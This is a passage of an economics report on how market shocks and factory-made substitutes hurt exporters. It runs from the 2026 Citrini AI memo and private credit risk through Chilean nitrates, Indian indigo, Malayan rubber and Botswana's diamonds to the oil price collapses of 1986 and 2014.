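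On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points, and TheStreet Pro called the Citrini memo the main reason. In the memo, AI shopping assistants avoid card fees. Visa fell about 4.4%, Mastercard 6.3% and American Express 7.9%, according to Jaupi's *Credit Card Stocks Fall After Citrini AI Report*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. But the market was already nervous. Eleven days earlier, shares in the advertising software company AppLovin had fallen 19.7% even though it reported better profits than analysts expected (Fortune, 2026). The memo contained no new facts about any company, so it probably gave investors a clearer story for a fear they already had.

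Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* identifies two doubtful assumptions, that companies can cut staff so quickly and that the US government would do little about it. The second assumption is harder to defend because the memo itself describes a government that sees the problem early.

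Software shares struggled until April and then recovered. By mid-October one software fund had gained 41%, enough to reverse a fall of about 29% (Ehsan, 2026, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*). The sector had reached its highest level of the year by 6 October because analysts expected higher earnings, according to Jose (2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*). By late November, software and chip shares had performed about equally since January (Herbert, 2026, *Software Companies' Shares Survive the AI Retreat*). In the memo, software shares fall by 40% to 60% in 2026, so that part of it was wrong. The loan defaults it describes could still happen, because they begin only in the second half of 2027 and a sector average can rise while some companies in it fail.

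### Finland after Nokia

Nokia suffered a lasting loss to new competitors. In 2000 the Finnish company was on its way to dominating the world market for mobile phones and produced about 4% of Finland's GDP and a fifth of the country's exports. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, phones running Google's Android followed, and in 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. Phone buyers around the world benefited. Finland's output fell by about 8% in 2009 and took roughly a decade to return to its 2008 level.

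Nokia's decline accounts for only part of Finland's downturn. If a firm that makes 4% of GDP loses half its output over five years, and the workers it lays off don't find other jobs, growth is 0.4 percentage points a year lower. That is a large part of the growth lost in a weak decade but only a small part of an 8% fall in one year, most of which came from the world financial crisis. Paper exports were also shrinking, partly because people had begun to read on screens, and trade with Russia later weakened. Finland uses the euro, so its currency couldn't fall to make its other exports cheaper.

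The Finnish case suggests that one firm's fall becomes a national shock when the firm is large relative to the economy and the country has few other exports that can expand quickly. A large fall in share value isn't enough on its own. Nvidia's one-day loss in market value equalled about 2% of annual American output, but its employees' pay and its orders to its chip manufacturers did not change that day. Nokia's decline reduced wages, tax revenue and orders to local suppliers in Finland over several years. Nokia survived as a maker of network equipment and never defaulted, so little of this damage passed through its lenders.

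### How losses could spread through lenders

*Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of the Bank for International Settlements' annual economic report, describes when lenders would spread the damage. The bank, which central banks own, is most worried about private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. Funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology firms in five years, and these loans now make up about 15% of their portfolios. Several funds often lend to the same software company. Banks lend to the funds and insurers invest in them, but outsiders can't easily see how much.

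Private credit is better protected against runs than banks were in 2008 because investors commit their money for years and can't all demand it back in a week. Citrini Research acknowledges this objection to its own scenario, but argues that much of the committed money belongs to life insurers. In its scenario, the loans go bad, regulators require the insurers to hold more capital against them, and the insurers have to raise money or sell assets when nobody wants to buy. The BIS found an early weakness in the protection, as some funds that sell to ordinary savers have sold assets to meet heavy withdrawal requests, although their contracts did not oblige them to.

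The direct losses look manageable. If every AI and technology loan in a typical fund lost 42% of its value, as Zendesk's does in the memo, the fund would lose about 6% of its portfolio. A fund that had borrowed half its money would lose roughly 13% of its investors' stake. Losses of that size would hurt an insurer with diversified investments, but wouldn't by themselves bring it down. The BIS is more concerned that lenders who can't tell who holds the bad loans may stop lending to small and medium-sized companies in general, which employ a large share of workers.

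The BIS warns mostly about a bubble, in which AI disappoints investors, rather than an upside shock. The five largest cloud companies are spending more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026, some of it borrowed. Earlier booms built on real inventions, such as railways and the internet, ended in recessions. A fund that lends to both data centres and software firms has some protection, because the data centre loans are in danger if AI disappoints and the software loans are in danger if it succeeds. A sudden drop in the cost of running AI could hurt both kinds of borrower, by leaving data centres half empty and making software easier to copy. In January 2025 investors feared such a fall in demand for data centres, but it didn't happen.

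The usual reply is that shareholders are supposed to bear such losses. They chose the risk, they can spread their money over hundreds of firms, and limited liability means they can't lose more than they invested. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, they also earn a fair return on average across all new technologies, including those whose stock prices crash. Government rescues would encourage shareholders to take more risk and would keep outdated firms alive.

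That is a good argument for the first 30 of losses in the leverage example, which fall on shareholders. It doesn't cover the next 5, which fall on lenders, including insurers that invest pension savings people believe are safe. It also doesn't cover employees, who can't spread their risk across many careers. The argument covers more of the losses when firms borrow less, since shareholders in a firm with debts of 30 could absorb a 70% fall in its value on their own. A state that takes 80% of a mine's rent also bears most of the risk a shareholder would, but it has usually already committed the money to teachers, soldiers and pensioners.

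## Exports destroyed by a substitute

When a factory can make a commodity at a known cost, producers of the natural version can't charge much more than that for long, because customers switch to the factory's product and high prices encourage investors to build more factories. In the earlier example of the $55 substitute, one state owned all the mines, and they had the same costs. Real commodities come from mines and farms with very different costs, which affects who loses first and how quickly the price falls.

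### How a substitute caps the price

Suppose three countries supply the 10 million tonnes that sell for $100 a tonne. Country A produces 4 million tonnes at a cost of $40 a tonne, country B 3 million at $65 and country C 3 million at $90. When the first factories push the price down to $90, C's mines stop earning a normal return and begin to close. Each closure reduces supply, so the price stays near $90 until the factories have replaced everything C used to sell. The same thing happens at $65, when B's mines close.

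At the elasticity of 0.4 used earlier, the factories must make about 7.8 million tonnes a year before the price reaches $55, compared with 1.8 million tonnes when every mine had costs of $40. High-cost producers therefore protect low-cost ones for a while, and A's government might see its neighbours' mines close for several years before it bears the full loss. A's loss is then larger, at $45 of rent a tonne against C's $10.

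The price cap set by the substitute usually falls, because manufacturers cut their costs with practice. Mines can cut their costs too, and some keep operating at prices below their full cost because their owners have already paid for the pit. The natural product can also sell above the cap when customers prefer it. If they will pay $20 extra, its price can settle $20 above the substitute's. In the four cases below, that premium was close to zero for fertiliser and dye, important for rubber, and very large but unreliable for diamonds.

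### Chile's nitrates

Chile took the nitrate deserts of Tarapacá and Antofagasta from Peru and Bolivia in a war that began in 1879. For the next few decades, Chile was the only large source of natural nitrate, which farmers used as fertiliser and armies needed for explosives. The government taxed each shipment, and from the 1890s to the First World War this tax brought in about half of its ordinary revenue. Chile didn't introduce a general income tax until 1924.

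In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air, and in 1913 the chemical company BASF opened the first factory. The First World War hid the threat to Chile's nitrate exports, because the Allies bought Chilean nitrate for their shells. Meanwhile, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chile, so Germany built enormous ammonia plants. After 1918 these plants switched to fertiliser and other countries built their own. Chile's share of the world's nitrogen supply fell from more than half in 1913 to less than a tenth by the mid-1930s.

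The threat to Chile's nitrate exports was hard to see in their tonnage, because world demand for fertiliser grew quickly in the 1920s. Chile shipped nearly as much nitrate in 1929 as in its best wartime years, though at falling prices. The American Guggenheim family introduced a cheaper extraction method that kept some fields competitive. The government borrowed heavily in New York to pay for public works, which made the weakening of its main tax easier to ignore.

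Between 1929 and 1932 the value of Chile's exports fell by more than 80%, and a League of Nations survey ranked Chile as the country that the Depression had hit hardest. The nitrate fields employed nearly 60,000 people at the start of the slump and fewer than 10,000 at its lowest point. Chile could no longer borrow in New York. In July 1931 the government stopped paying its foreign debts, and President Carlos Ibáñez resigned the same month.

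The state first tried to rescue the industry by merging it into a single company, COSACH. Under a law of 1930, the state gave up the export tax in return for half of COSACH's shares, and the company took on the producers' debts. The tax had brought in revenue even when mines made no profit, but the shares would pay dividends only if COSACH was profitable. It never was, and the government of Arturo Alessandri dissolved it in January 1933. A new body, COVENSA, received a monopoly on sales in 1934. It bought nitrate from the producers at cost, sold it abroad and gave the state a quarter of the profit. As the only seller, it could bargain with the European makers of synthetic nitrogen over market shares, but it couldn't raise its price above theirs. COVENSA kept a smaller industry going but didn't restore the state's old revenue.

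Comparing nitrates with copper helps separate the effect of Haber's invention from that of the Depression. Chile's copper mines went through the same slump, and in 1932 the United States also put a tariff on copper, but copper could not be made synthetically. By 1937 Chile was producing more copper than in 1929 but less than half as much nitrate. The comparison is rough, because rearmament raised demand for copper in particular. It suggests that the Depression caused most of the sudden fall in nitrate output and that synthetic ammonia explains why nitrates didn't recover afterwards. Chile's government later depended on copper income instead, and eventually wrote rules for saving some of it.

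### Indian indigo

The German chemist Adolf von Baeyer first made indigo in a laboratory around 1880, but his method was far too expensive for factory production. BASF began selling synthetic indigo in 1897, roughly 17 years later, after spending about 18 million gold marks, more than its share capital. It succeeded with a process that started from naphthalene, a cheap by-product of coal tar.

After that, the natural dye quickly lost its market. World production of plant indigo fell from about 19,000 tonnes in 1897 to about 1,000 tonnes in 1914, and most of the loss was in India. Natural indigo earned no premium because the synthetic version had the same active molecule and a more consistent strength, which made it easier for dyers to use. Growers tried higher-yielding plants and paid for chemical research, but a better crop could only slow the decline.

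The First World War was an unplanned test of whether synthetic dye had caused the decline in Indian indigo exports. Indian farmers planted much more indigo when the blockade stopped German dyes from reaching British customers, and gave it up again when synthetic supplies returned.

The loss had little effect on the government of British India, which drew most of its revenue from land taxes, salt and opium. Indigo made up no more than about a twentieth of exports. The costs fell on growers. In the Champaran district of Bihar, European planters had long required tenants to grow indigo on part of their land. Once indigo was no longer worth growing, the planters passed much of their loss to the tenants, who had never received the profits, by charging them higher rents or lump sums for release from that duty. Mohandas Gandhi took up the tenants' complaint in 1917, and the government abolished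 the system the following year.

### Why natural rubber survived

The German chemist Fritz Hofmann patented a process for making synthetic rubber in 1909. Synthetic rubber remained expensive until the Second World War, when Japan's conquest of South-East Asia cut the United States off from about nine tenths of its natural rubber. American factories made about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941 and more than 700,000 in 1945. By the early 1960s the world was using more synthetic than natural rubber.

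In 1960, rubber made up more than half the exports of Malaya, which became part of Malaysia in 1963. The price of rubber roughly halved between 1960 and 1968, but output rose by more than half over the same decade, so export earnings fell much less than the price. Since the early 1950s, a tax on rubber exports had funded payments to growers who replaced old trees with new varieties, which yielded about three times as much rubber per hectare. Many growers also moved into palm oil, and Malaysia became the world's largest exporter of it.

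Falling costs alone wouldn't have kept natural rubber in the market. Its long, regular molecules line up when stretched, which makes it resist tearing and heat better than the most common synthetic kinds. Aircraft and heavy lorry tyres still need it. Radial tyres, which spread in the 1970s, use more of it than older designs did, and rising oil prices in that decade made synthetic rubber more expensive. Natural rubber's share of world use fell to around 30% in the late 1970s and has since recovered to more than 40%. Malaya was partly lucky, since nobody in 1950 could have counted on the spread of radial tyres or the rise in oil prices.

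### Botswana's diamonds

Diamonds have historically provided at least 70% of Botswana's exports, a third of government revenue and about a quarter of GDP, according to allAfrica's *Botswana's Boko Doubles Down on Diamond Industry* (2026), which summarises an analysis for the Institute for Security Studies. Debswana, which the government owns jointly with the diamond producer De Beers, does most of the mining.

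The International Monetary Fund staff report *Botswana* (2025) gives a short history of synthetic diamonds. The American company General Electric made them for industrial use in the 1950s. It produced a gem-quality stone in 1971, but its stones were yellowish and cost too much to compete with mined ones. Around 2015, factories still made fewer than a million rough carats a year for jewellery. The forecast for 2025 was 25 million, about as much as Botswana mined in 2023. Most producers are Chinese or Indian, and wholesale prices of synthetic diamonds have fallen by 90% since 2019.

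Lab-grown diamonds have the same chemistry as mined ones and look the same to the naked eye, yet buyers still pay much more for mined stones. A one-carat mined diamond sells for about $4,220 and a lab-grown one for $800; at three carats, the prices are about $55,255 and $3,735. If buyers saw them as the same product, the price of mined diamonds would have to fall by at least four fifths. Instead, Botswana has lost some customers entirely and sold to the rest at a lower price.

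The slump began in the third quarter of 2023, according to *Growth set to rise as mining powers back* (Mguni, Timothy and Dikuelo, 2026). This was more than fifty years after the first gem-quality synthetic diamond was made, but only about eight years after factory-made diamonds reached the jewellery market. In 2024 Botswana's mining output fell by 24%, its diamond trading fell by 34%, and its economy shrank by 3%. The country mined 25.1 million carats in 2023 and 17.9 million in 2024, and the IMF expected 14.8 million in 2025.

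In the worked example, low-cost mines keep producing at full capacity when the price falls. Botswana's mines are among the most profitable diamond mines in the world, but the country supplies so much of the market that it can support the price by holding stones back. At first it didn't cut production enough, and by the end of 2025 it had 12 million carats in stock, against a government limit of 6.5 million, according to a finance ministry paper reported by the news site Modern Ghana. The ministry expected rough diamonds to fetch $99.30 a carat, down from $128.80 in 2024. Botswana's terms of trade, on the IMF's index, fell 53%, from 165 in 2022 to a forecast 77 in 2025.

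The ministry forecast mineral revenue of 10.3 billion pula ($770m) for the financial year 2025/26, which ended in March 2026, compared with a long-run average of 25.3 billion. It expected the shortfall to last, with the "possibility of a non-recovery". In February the government put the figure at 12.06 billion, according to Botswana Daily News' *Fiscal position remains unchanged* (2026). That was still less than half the average.

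### Where the deficit came from

The IMF's figures show how the loss affected the budget. All are percentages of GDP, and the 2025/26 figures are forecasts from late 2025.

| | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral revenue | 13.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Customs union payments | 5.4 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Total revenue | 29.1 | 28.2 | 26.1 | 24.1 |
| Spending | 29.1 | 32.4 | 33.2 | 32.9 |
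| Balance | 0.0 | −4.3 | −7.1 | −8.8 |

Mineral revenue fell by 11.4 points in two years. Customs revenue that Botswana shares with South Africa and three smaller neighbours offset 5.1 of those points, and other income offset 3.3, leaving a gap of 3 points. Spending rose by 4.1 points over the same period, so higher spending accounted for more than half of the 2024/25 deficit. Botswana was lucky to receive the customs payments, which depend largely on what the whole region imports, and the IMF expected them to shrink.

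The damage spread beyond mining. The finance minister's *2026 Budget Speech* to parliament (Gaolathe, 2026) attributes weak growth in construction, transport and manufacturing to their reliance on public spending that diamonds had paid for. According to the IMF, the government also delayed payments to suppliers and state-owned companies, and was late in passing on mortgage payments it had deducted from public employees' salaries.

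### Savings that had already gone

Botswana had prepared for a fall in diamond income better than most exporters. In 1994 it set up the Pula Fund, which the central bank manages, to invest part of the country's diamond earnings abroad for the long term. The Government Investment Account holds the government's share of these savings. In 2001 the government's financial assets exceeded its debts by 71% of GDP.

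Gaolathe told parliament that the account had peaked at 37.2 billion pula in 2014 and had fallen to 2.91 billion by November 2025. Most of the money was gone before the diamond slump began. The IMF's report lists the 2008 financial crisis, a fall in the diamond market in 2014 and the Covid-19 pandemic as causes, along with spending that never fully adjusted to a long decline in mineral revenue. By March 2023, a few months before the slump, the government's total deposits at the central bank were 5.5% of GDP, less than the fall in mineral revenue over the following year.

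The government replaced savings with debt. Domestic debt rose from 27.2 billion to 56.06 billion pula and external debt from 16.4 billion to 27.88 billion, according to allAfrica's *Botswana* (2026). Public debt rose from 22% of GDP in 2023 to nearly 40%, the legal limit, in 2025. Parliament raised the limit to 60% in early 2026. Botswana Daily News' *Fiscal discipline weakens amid rising debt* (2026) attributes these percentages to Satu Kahkonen, a World Bank official who warned that debt was on course to become unsustainable. The IMF's directors had generally supported a higher limit, provided it was temporary and came with a plan to reduce the deficit.

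The government raised its legal borrowing limit, but investors bought few of its bonds and demanded higher interest. It therefore turned to foreign institutions, including the African Development Bank, which lent $304m, and the OPEC Fund, which lent $200m.

### Separating the substitute from China and the tariffs

The IMF's report attributes the fall in demand in 2023 and 2024 to lab-grown stones, a shift to other luxuries and weaker buying in China. Mining output had already fallen 24% by the time the United States imposed tariffs in 2025, at 15% on Botswana's goods and an average of 28% on the countries that polish and resell its diamonds. The tariffs can explain part of the further cuts in 2025 and the slow recovery, but not the start of the slump.

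The fall in Chinese demand is harder to separate from the effect of lab-grown diamonds, although geography helps. More than three quarters of world demand for lab-grown diamonds comes from the United States, so most Chinese shoppers who stopped buying natural diamonds were not switching to lab-grown ones. Botswana would have lost those sales even without the technology.

Botswana's minerals minister, Bogolo Kenewendo, told Mguni and her co-authors that US sales of natural diamonds had shrunk by about 3.3% a year before growing by 5% or 6% in 2026. A fall of that size in the largest market can't by itself explain a 24% cut in mining. Retailers and polishers had probably been selling from stock and ordering less than they sold, which turns a small fall in retail sales into a much larger fall in orders from mines. The minister has an incentive to sound optimistic, and the sales figure leaves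 out customers who would have bought mined stones if no alternative had existed. But if lab-grown diamonds were the only cause, US sales of natural stones should not have recovered while lab-grown ones remained so cheap.

The IMF expects mineral revenue to recover from its low of 1.9% of GDP to 5.6% by the end of the decade, compared with 13.3% in 2022/23. This suggests that roughly two thirds of the loss is permanent. Lab-grown stones account for at most that two thirds, because 2022/23 was a good year for diamonds and Chinese demand may stay weak as well. Most likely, lab-grown stones caused much of the lasting loss, while weak Chinese demand and the running down of stocks made the fall so abrupt.

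### What Botswana tried

Unlike Finland after Nokia's decline, Botswana controls its own currency. Its central bank lets the pula slide against a basket of other currencies at a fixed pace. In July 2025 it raised that pace from 1.51% to 2.76% a year and allowed much wider trading margins. Within months the pula's market rate had fallen 6.3% against the US dollar and 8.9% against the South African rand. A cheaper pula makes imports more expensive and gives exporters more pula for each dollar they earn. Gaolathe said that without the changes the country would have run out of foreign reserves by the first half of 2026. Reserves instead reached about 56 billion pula in March, their highest since October 2024 (Mguni, 2026, *Foreign reserves tick up*).

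Devaluation works better when a country has other exports ready to expand. Botswana's copper sales rose strongly in 2024, but not enough to replace diamonds. In 2025, President Duma Boko launched a programme of about 200 projects meant to diversify the economy, most of which depend on private investors.

The government also cut spending. Gaolathe reported that after the finance ministry took over approval of purchase orders in July 2025, monthly spending through these orders fell from about 1.14 billion to 584 million pula. The ministry also banned official travel and suspended 132 building projects still at the planning stage. Mguni (2026) reported in *Softer spending eases 2025-26 deficit by 36%* that the 2025/26 deficit was 16.3 billion pula instead of the forecast 25.5 billion, mostly because spending had slowed.

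By the autumn of 2026 the government had cut its deficit forecast for 2026/27 from 26.35 billion pula to 9.26 billion, or 3.1% of GDP. *Botswana's P2.5 billion surplus* (Tabane, 2026) reported the first quarterly surplus in nearly three years, and officials raised their 2026 growth forecast to 3.8%. But *Botswana cuts deficit forecast after revenue boost* (Masendu, 2026) traces much of the extra revenue to an unexpectedly large transfer from the central bank, which may not happen again.

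Botswana's government had 7.9 billion pula in its accounts on 19 November, of which 5.9 billion was borrowed, according to *Botswana faces painful choices as debt mounts* (Monnaatlala, 2026). The government expected to collect another 5.6 billion and spend 19.9 billion by the end of December, which would leave it 6.4 billion short. S&P had already cut Botswana's credit rating to the lowest investment grade in March. The finance ministry's top official, Tshokologo Kganetsano, told lawmakers that ministries could no longer plan on diamond revenue returning to its old level.

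Boko's largest bet, however, is on diamonds. In November he announced that Botswana would double its stake in De Beers to 30%, as part of a consortium's proposed purchase of the mining group Anglo American's 85% share. Motseta (2026) noted in *Diamond-rich Botswana says it will increase its stake in De Beers* that the deal was not final. A larger stake would give Botswana more say over marketing and supply. About 70% of De Beers' diamonds come from Botswana, so the country gains more than anyone if the company persuades shoppers that mined stones are special. But dividends from De Beers will be low in the same years as mineral taxes, so the stake adds to the risk that Botswana most needs to reduce. The IMF had advised against increasing it.

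### What made a case severe

In Chile and Botswana the losses fell on the state, whereas in India they fell on planters and tenants. The clearest difference is that the Chilean and Botswanan governments relied on rent from a single product. Heavy dependence on one export wasn't enough to cause a crisis, since Malaya avoided one even though it depended on rubber in 1960 as much as many diamond exporters did on diamonds. Malaya's rubber came from many growers who owned their land and could produce more, replant or change crops when the price fell. A government that collects rent from a few mines doesn't have those options.

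How closely the substitute matched the natural product also mattered. Plants absorb nitrogen from a factory as readily as nitrogen from the desert, and synthetic indigo colours cloth as well as the natural dye. Rubber growers kept the customers who needed properties that synthetic rubber lacked. Synthetic diamonds are chemically the same as natural ones, so natural stones keep their premium only as long as shoppers care where a stone came from.

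Both severe cases also coincided with a wider fall in demand, which made a gradual decline sudden and frightened lenders at the same time. These four cases can't show how bad a substitute would be without such a slump, because Chile and Botswana both had the rent, the slump and the rising debt.

A long gap between discovery and lost revenue did not by itself protect exporters. Chile had 16 years between BASF's first ammonia factory and the crash of 1929, and Botswana had about eight between the arrival of lab-grown diamond jewellery and the slump in its own diamond sales. Malaya used the time to tax rubber and pay for new trees while the price was still high enough. Chile spent the 1920s borrowing, and Botswana had used up most of its savings before the diamond market turned. In all four cases, much of the delay was spent making the substitute cheap enough to sell, and AI could shorten that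 kind of work.

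## Oil price collapses and exporters' budgets

Dozens of governments depend partly on oil revenue, and the price of oil can fall much faster than the price of Botswana's diamonds did. Baumeister and Kilian (2016), in *Understanding the Decline in the Price of Oil since June 2014*, list falls of 56% in early 1986, 67% in late 2008 and 44% in the second half of 2014. A new drilling technology contributed to the last of these. Although no factory-made substitute caused any of the three, they are still the best record of how a sudden loss of resource rent affects a state.

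### Why a small shift moves the price so far

Suppose drivers switch to electric cars and the world wants 4% less oil at the going price. Producers are still pumping the old amount, so the price falls until buyers use more, producers pump less and the 4% gap closes. The size of the fall depends on two elasticities:

fall in price ≈ loss of demand ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

In the first year or so, the price elasticities of oil supply and demand are both low, perhaps 0.1 each. A 1% price cut then narrows the gap between supply and demand by only 0.2% of the market, so a 4% loss of demand lowers the price by 20%. Over a decade, people can replace their cars and boilers, and producers can stop looking for new fields. If both elasticities rise to 0.5, a 1% price cut narrows the gap by 1% of the market, and the same loss of demand lowers the price by only 4%.

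Oil demand responds slowly to price because most people have to drive to work in the car they already own, and supply responds slowly because a finished well costs little to run. Baumeister and Kilian cite research showing that it rarely pays to cut output from an existing well, whatever price its owner expects, so producers adjust by drilling fewer new ones. *Much ado about nothing* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper, found that the world's oil supply hardly responds to price in the short run, and that the American shale boom did little to change this.

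Two checks suggest that the 20% is about right for a sudden shift. Kilian (2017), in *The Impact of the Fracking Boom on Arab Oil Producers*, notes that the outbreak of the Iran-Iraq war in 1980 removed about 4% of world output and that the price then rose by about 10%. Baumeister and Kilian estimate that an unexpected 1% rise in output lowers the price by close to $5 a barrel after three months, or 4% to 8% of the price in 2014. A 4% surprise in output could therefore move the price by 10% to about 30%.

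The gap between the two results, 20% and 4%, comes only from the speed of the change. If producers saw the 4% loss coming years ahead, they would drill fewer wells and the price would barely dip. If it took them by surprise, an exporter selling at $100 would get $80 at first, and the price would take years to climb back towards $96. A substitute that kept taking more of the market each year could hold the price down for much longer.

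### From the price to the budget

A hypothetical state exports 500 million barrels a year at $100. Each barrel costs $20 to produce, and the government takes 80% of the remaining $80, which brings in $32bn. Other taxes raise $8bn and spending is $40bn, so the budget balances. The break-even price, the oil price at which an exporter's budget balances, is therefore $100. One unit of the local currency, the crown, buys one dollar.

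When the oil price halves, export receipts also fall by half within weeks, since most contracts follow the market price. Production costs stay the same, so the government's oil revenue falls by more than half, from $32bn to $12bn. The government is then $20bn short, which is half of what it spends.

The country is also short of dollars. Suppose it imports $45bn of goods and services a year. Its exports used to exceed that by $5bn, and now they fall $20bn short. If the central bank has promised to keep the crown at one dollar, it has to sell its foreign reserves to anyone who needs dollars for imports. Reserves of $60bn would last three years if only importers bought them, but they usually fall faster because people who expect the promise to fail buy dollars early.

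The central bank can instead let the crown fall. If the dollar rises to 1.5 crowns, the same $12bn of oil revenue is worth 18 billion crowns, and the government can pay more of its salaries.

| | $100 oil | $50 oil, currency held | $50 oil, currency falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export receipts (billion dollars) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Government oil revenue (billion crowns) | 32 | 12 | 18 |
| Other taxes (billion crowns) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
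| Spending (billion crowns) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Deficit (billion crowns) | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| Break-even price (dollars) | 100 | 100 | 73 |

A weaker currency shrinks the deficit by cutting the real pay of everyone paid in crowns, because imported food and medicine become more expensive. It also makes foreign debt more expensive to repay. A debt of $30bn that used to cost 30 billion crowns now costs 45 billion, just as the government needs to borrow more. A state with dollar debts, few other exports and a population that eats imported wheat may therefore gain little from a weaker currency.

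### The collapse of 1986

High oil prices in the 1970s paid for new fields in Alaska, the North Sea and Mexico. Saudi Arabia, the largest member of the exporters' cartel OPEC, tried to hold the price up by cutting its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 3 million in 1985. The price kept falling and other producers took its customers, so Saudi revenue fell. At the end of 1985 the government stopped holding back output. Baumeister and Kilian attribute much of the 1986 price collapse to lower demand for oil inventories, as buyers stopped worrying about what OPEC might do, and the rest to the extra Saudi oil.

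Saudi Arabia had saved a great deal during the boom. It ran budget deficits for most of the next 15 years, covering them first from its savings and then by borrowing at home. In 1986 it devalued the riyal to 3.75 to the dollar, where it has stayed since. By 1999 the government's debt was about as large as a year's output. The savings prevented a sudden crisis, but they also let the government put off cutting spending or raising taxes for much of that time.

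The Soviet Union had less room to adjust. Oil and gas earned more than half of its hard currency, the dollars and other convertible money it used to buy Western machinery and grain. Its Eastern European allies paid the average oil price of the past five years, so revenue from them fell later, but little of it was in dollars. The rouble was not convertible, and devaluing it would have done little for exports that were mostly fuel. The government could only cut imports and borrow. Foreign debt roughly doubled between 1985 and 1989.

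Falling oil prices were only one cause of the Soviet budget deficit, which grew from about 2% of GDP in 1985 to about 9% in 1988. The state also lost much of its vodka tax to an anti-alcohol campaign and granted generous wage rises. The government printed money to cover the deficit while keeping shop prices fixed, which led to shortages and queues. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's government for part of 1992, later blamed the oil price for the Soviet collapse. The timing fits, but a state with a balanced budget and a working price system would probably have survived the same loss of oil revenue.

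### What shale did to the price

American drillers had known for decades how to get oil out of shale by drilling sideways and cracking the rock with water under pressure, but they applied the method widely only when oil became expensive in the late 2000s. Kilian estimates that US shale output grew by about 4 million barrels a day between late 2008 and 2015, or some 4% of world production. According to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2018), shale accounted for nearly half of the growth in world oil output between 2010 and 2014. Forecasters repeatedly underestimated this growth. The International Energy Agency changed its outlook for US production 72 times in that period, and 66 of the changes were upward.

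Brent, the main international benchmark, fell from $112 a barrel in June 2014 to $31 in January 2016. Baumeister and Kilian studied the first $49 of that fall, up to December 2014. They fitted a statistical model to monthly data since 1973 on the oil price, world oil output, oil stocks and world economic activity. Using only information available in June 2014, the model predicted $27 of the $49. A simpler version with only the price and economic activity predicted $11, roughly in line with the falls in other industrial commodities, so they attribute that part to a slowing world economy. They attribute the other $16 of the $27 to oil output, and expectations of output, that had already turned out higher than expected. They attribute a further $9 to a change in price expectations in July and the last $13 to a weakening economy in December.

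In their estimates, only $16 of the fall, about a third, is clearly due to extra oil, including oil from Libya and Iraq as well as shale. The $9 could reflect expectations of higher output, pessimism about the economy, or both. They found no sign that OPEC's decision in November 2014 to keep pumping moved the price much. A surprise of that kind should have lowered oil stocks and raised economic activity, but the reverse happened in December.

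Kilian later estimated what the oil price would have been without the shale boom, assuming other producers had pumped the same amount. Brent would have been about $10 a barrel higher in mid-2014 and $5 higher a year later. The crash would have come at the same time and been about $6 larger, because it would have started from a higher price. The $10 estimate depends on how strongly buyers respond to prices. It falls to between $4 and $7 for other elasticities he considers reasonable, and rises to about $15 if the elasticity of demand is close to 0.1.

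Other estimates are both higher and lower. The World Bank attributes to supply about 60% of the fall up to early 2015 and about 40% of the fall in the second half of 2015 and early 2016. Prest (2018), in *Explanations for the 2014 Oil Price Decline*, finds no evidence that shale played a significant role and attributes the decline to weak demand. In Behar and Ritz's (2017) model, OPEC tolerates shale while it is small and fights for market share once it has grown, as OPEC did in 2014. If they are right, shale also lowered the price through OPEC's reaction, which Kilian's method leaves out because it holds other producers' output fixed.

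Kilian's result explains much of the disagreement. Shale had already lowered the price by about a tenth before June 2014, but trouble in Libya, Iran and Iraq kept the price high enough to hide the effect. Shale therefore explains little of the crash. Its larger effect came afterwards, because shale firms cut their average break-even cost from more than $70 a barrel in 2012 to under $50 in 2016 and 2017, and drilled more when the price rose. This put a falling cap on the oil price, as in the synthetic rubber and nitrate cases, except that the cheaper product was the same commodity.

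### Three exporters after 2014

World Bank researchers compared 31 oil-exporting developing economies and found that those with floating currencies and more varied exports held up better than those with fixed currencies and few other exports. Government debt rose by an average of 11.4 percentage points of GDP, compared with 0.9 in earlier price collapses, because many governments had entered this one with weaker budgets. Norway could increase its spending because it had a fund to draw on.

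Saudi Arabia kept the riyal fixed and drew on its savings. Its net foreign assets fell by about $90bn between mid-2014 and August 2015, and Kilian attributes 27% of that to shale. He estimates that shale had cost the country $102bn in revenue since late 2008. In December 2015 the government announced a budget that cut spending by 14%. Kilian calculated that the foreign assets would run out by early 2020 if they kept falling at the 2015 pace. They lasted longer because the oil price recovered to between $50 and $70 and the government borrowed abroad, raised fuel prices and introduced a value-added tax. At the end of 2019 the central bank still held about $500bn.

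Russia let the rouble float in November 2014. A dollar cost about 34 roubles in June 2014 and about 76 in January 2016. Over that period, the price of a barrel of Brent fell 72% in dollars but only 38% in roubles, from about 3,800 to about 2,360. The state could keep paying pensions and salaries in roubles, and its reserves stopped falling. The weaker rouble hurt Russian households, with inflation of about 13% during 2015 and a fall of about 9% in real wages. Western sanctions over Ukraine also weakened the currency, so oil doesn't explain all of this.

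Venezuela earned about 95% of its export revenue from oil. It had run large deficits even when oil was $100 a barrel, and its stabilisation fund, public savings meant to keep spending steady in bad years, was practically empty. The government kept the official exchange rate far above what the bolívar was worth and printed money to cover the deficit. It cut imports by about four fifths between 2012 and 2017 to keep paying foreign bondholders, but stopped paying them in late 2017.

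Venezuela's oil output then fell too, by about 40% between 2015 and 2018, because the state oil company could no longer pay contractors or buy parts. American financial sanctions from August 2017 made this worse. The worked example assumes that output stays the same when the price falls, but in Venezuela the shortage of dollars also reduced output, so a recovering price could not repair the budget. Neighbouring Colombia, which floated its currency and depended less on oil, grew more slowly after the same price collapse but avoided a recession.

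### Why cheap oil did so little for growth

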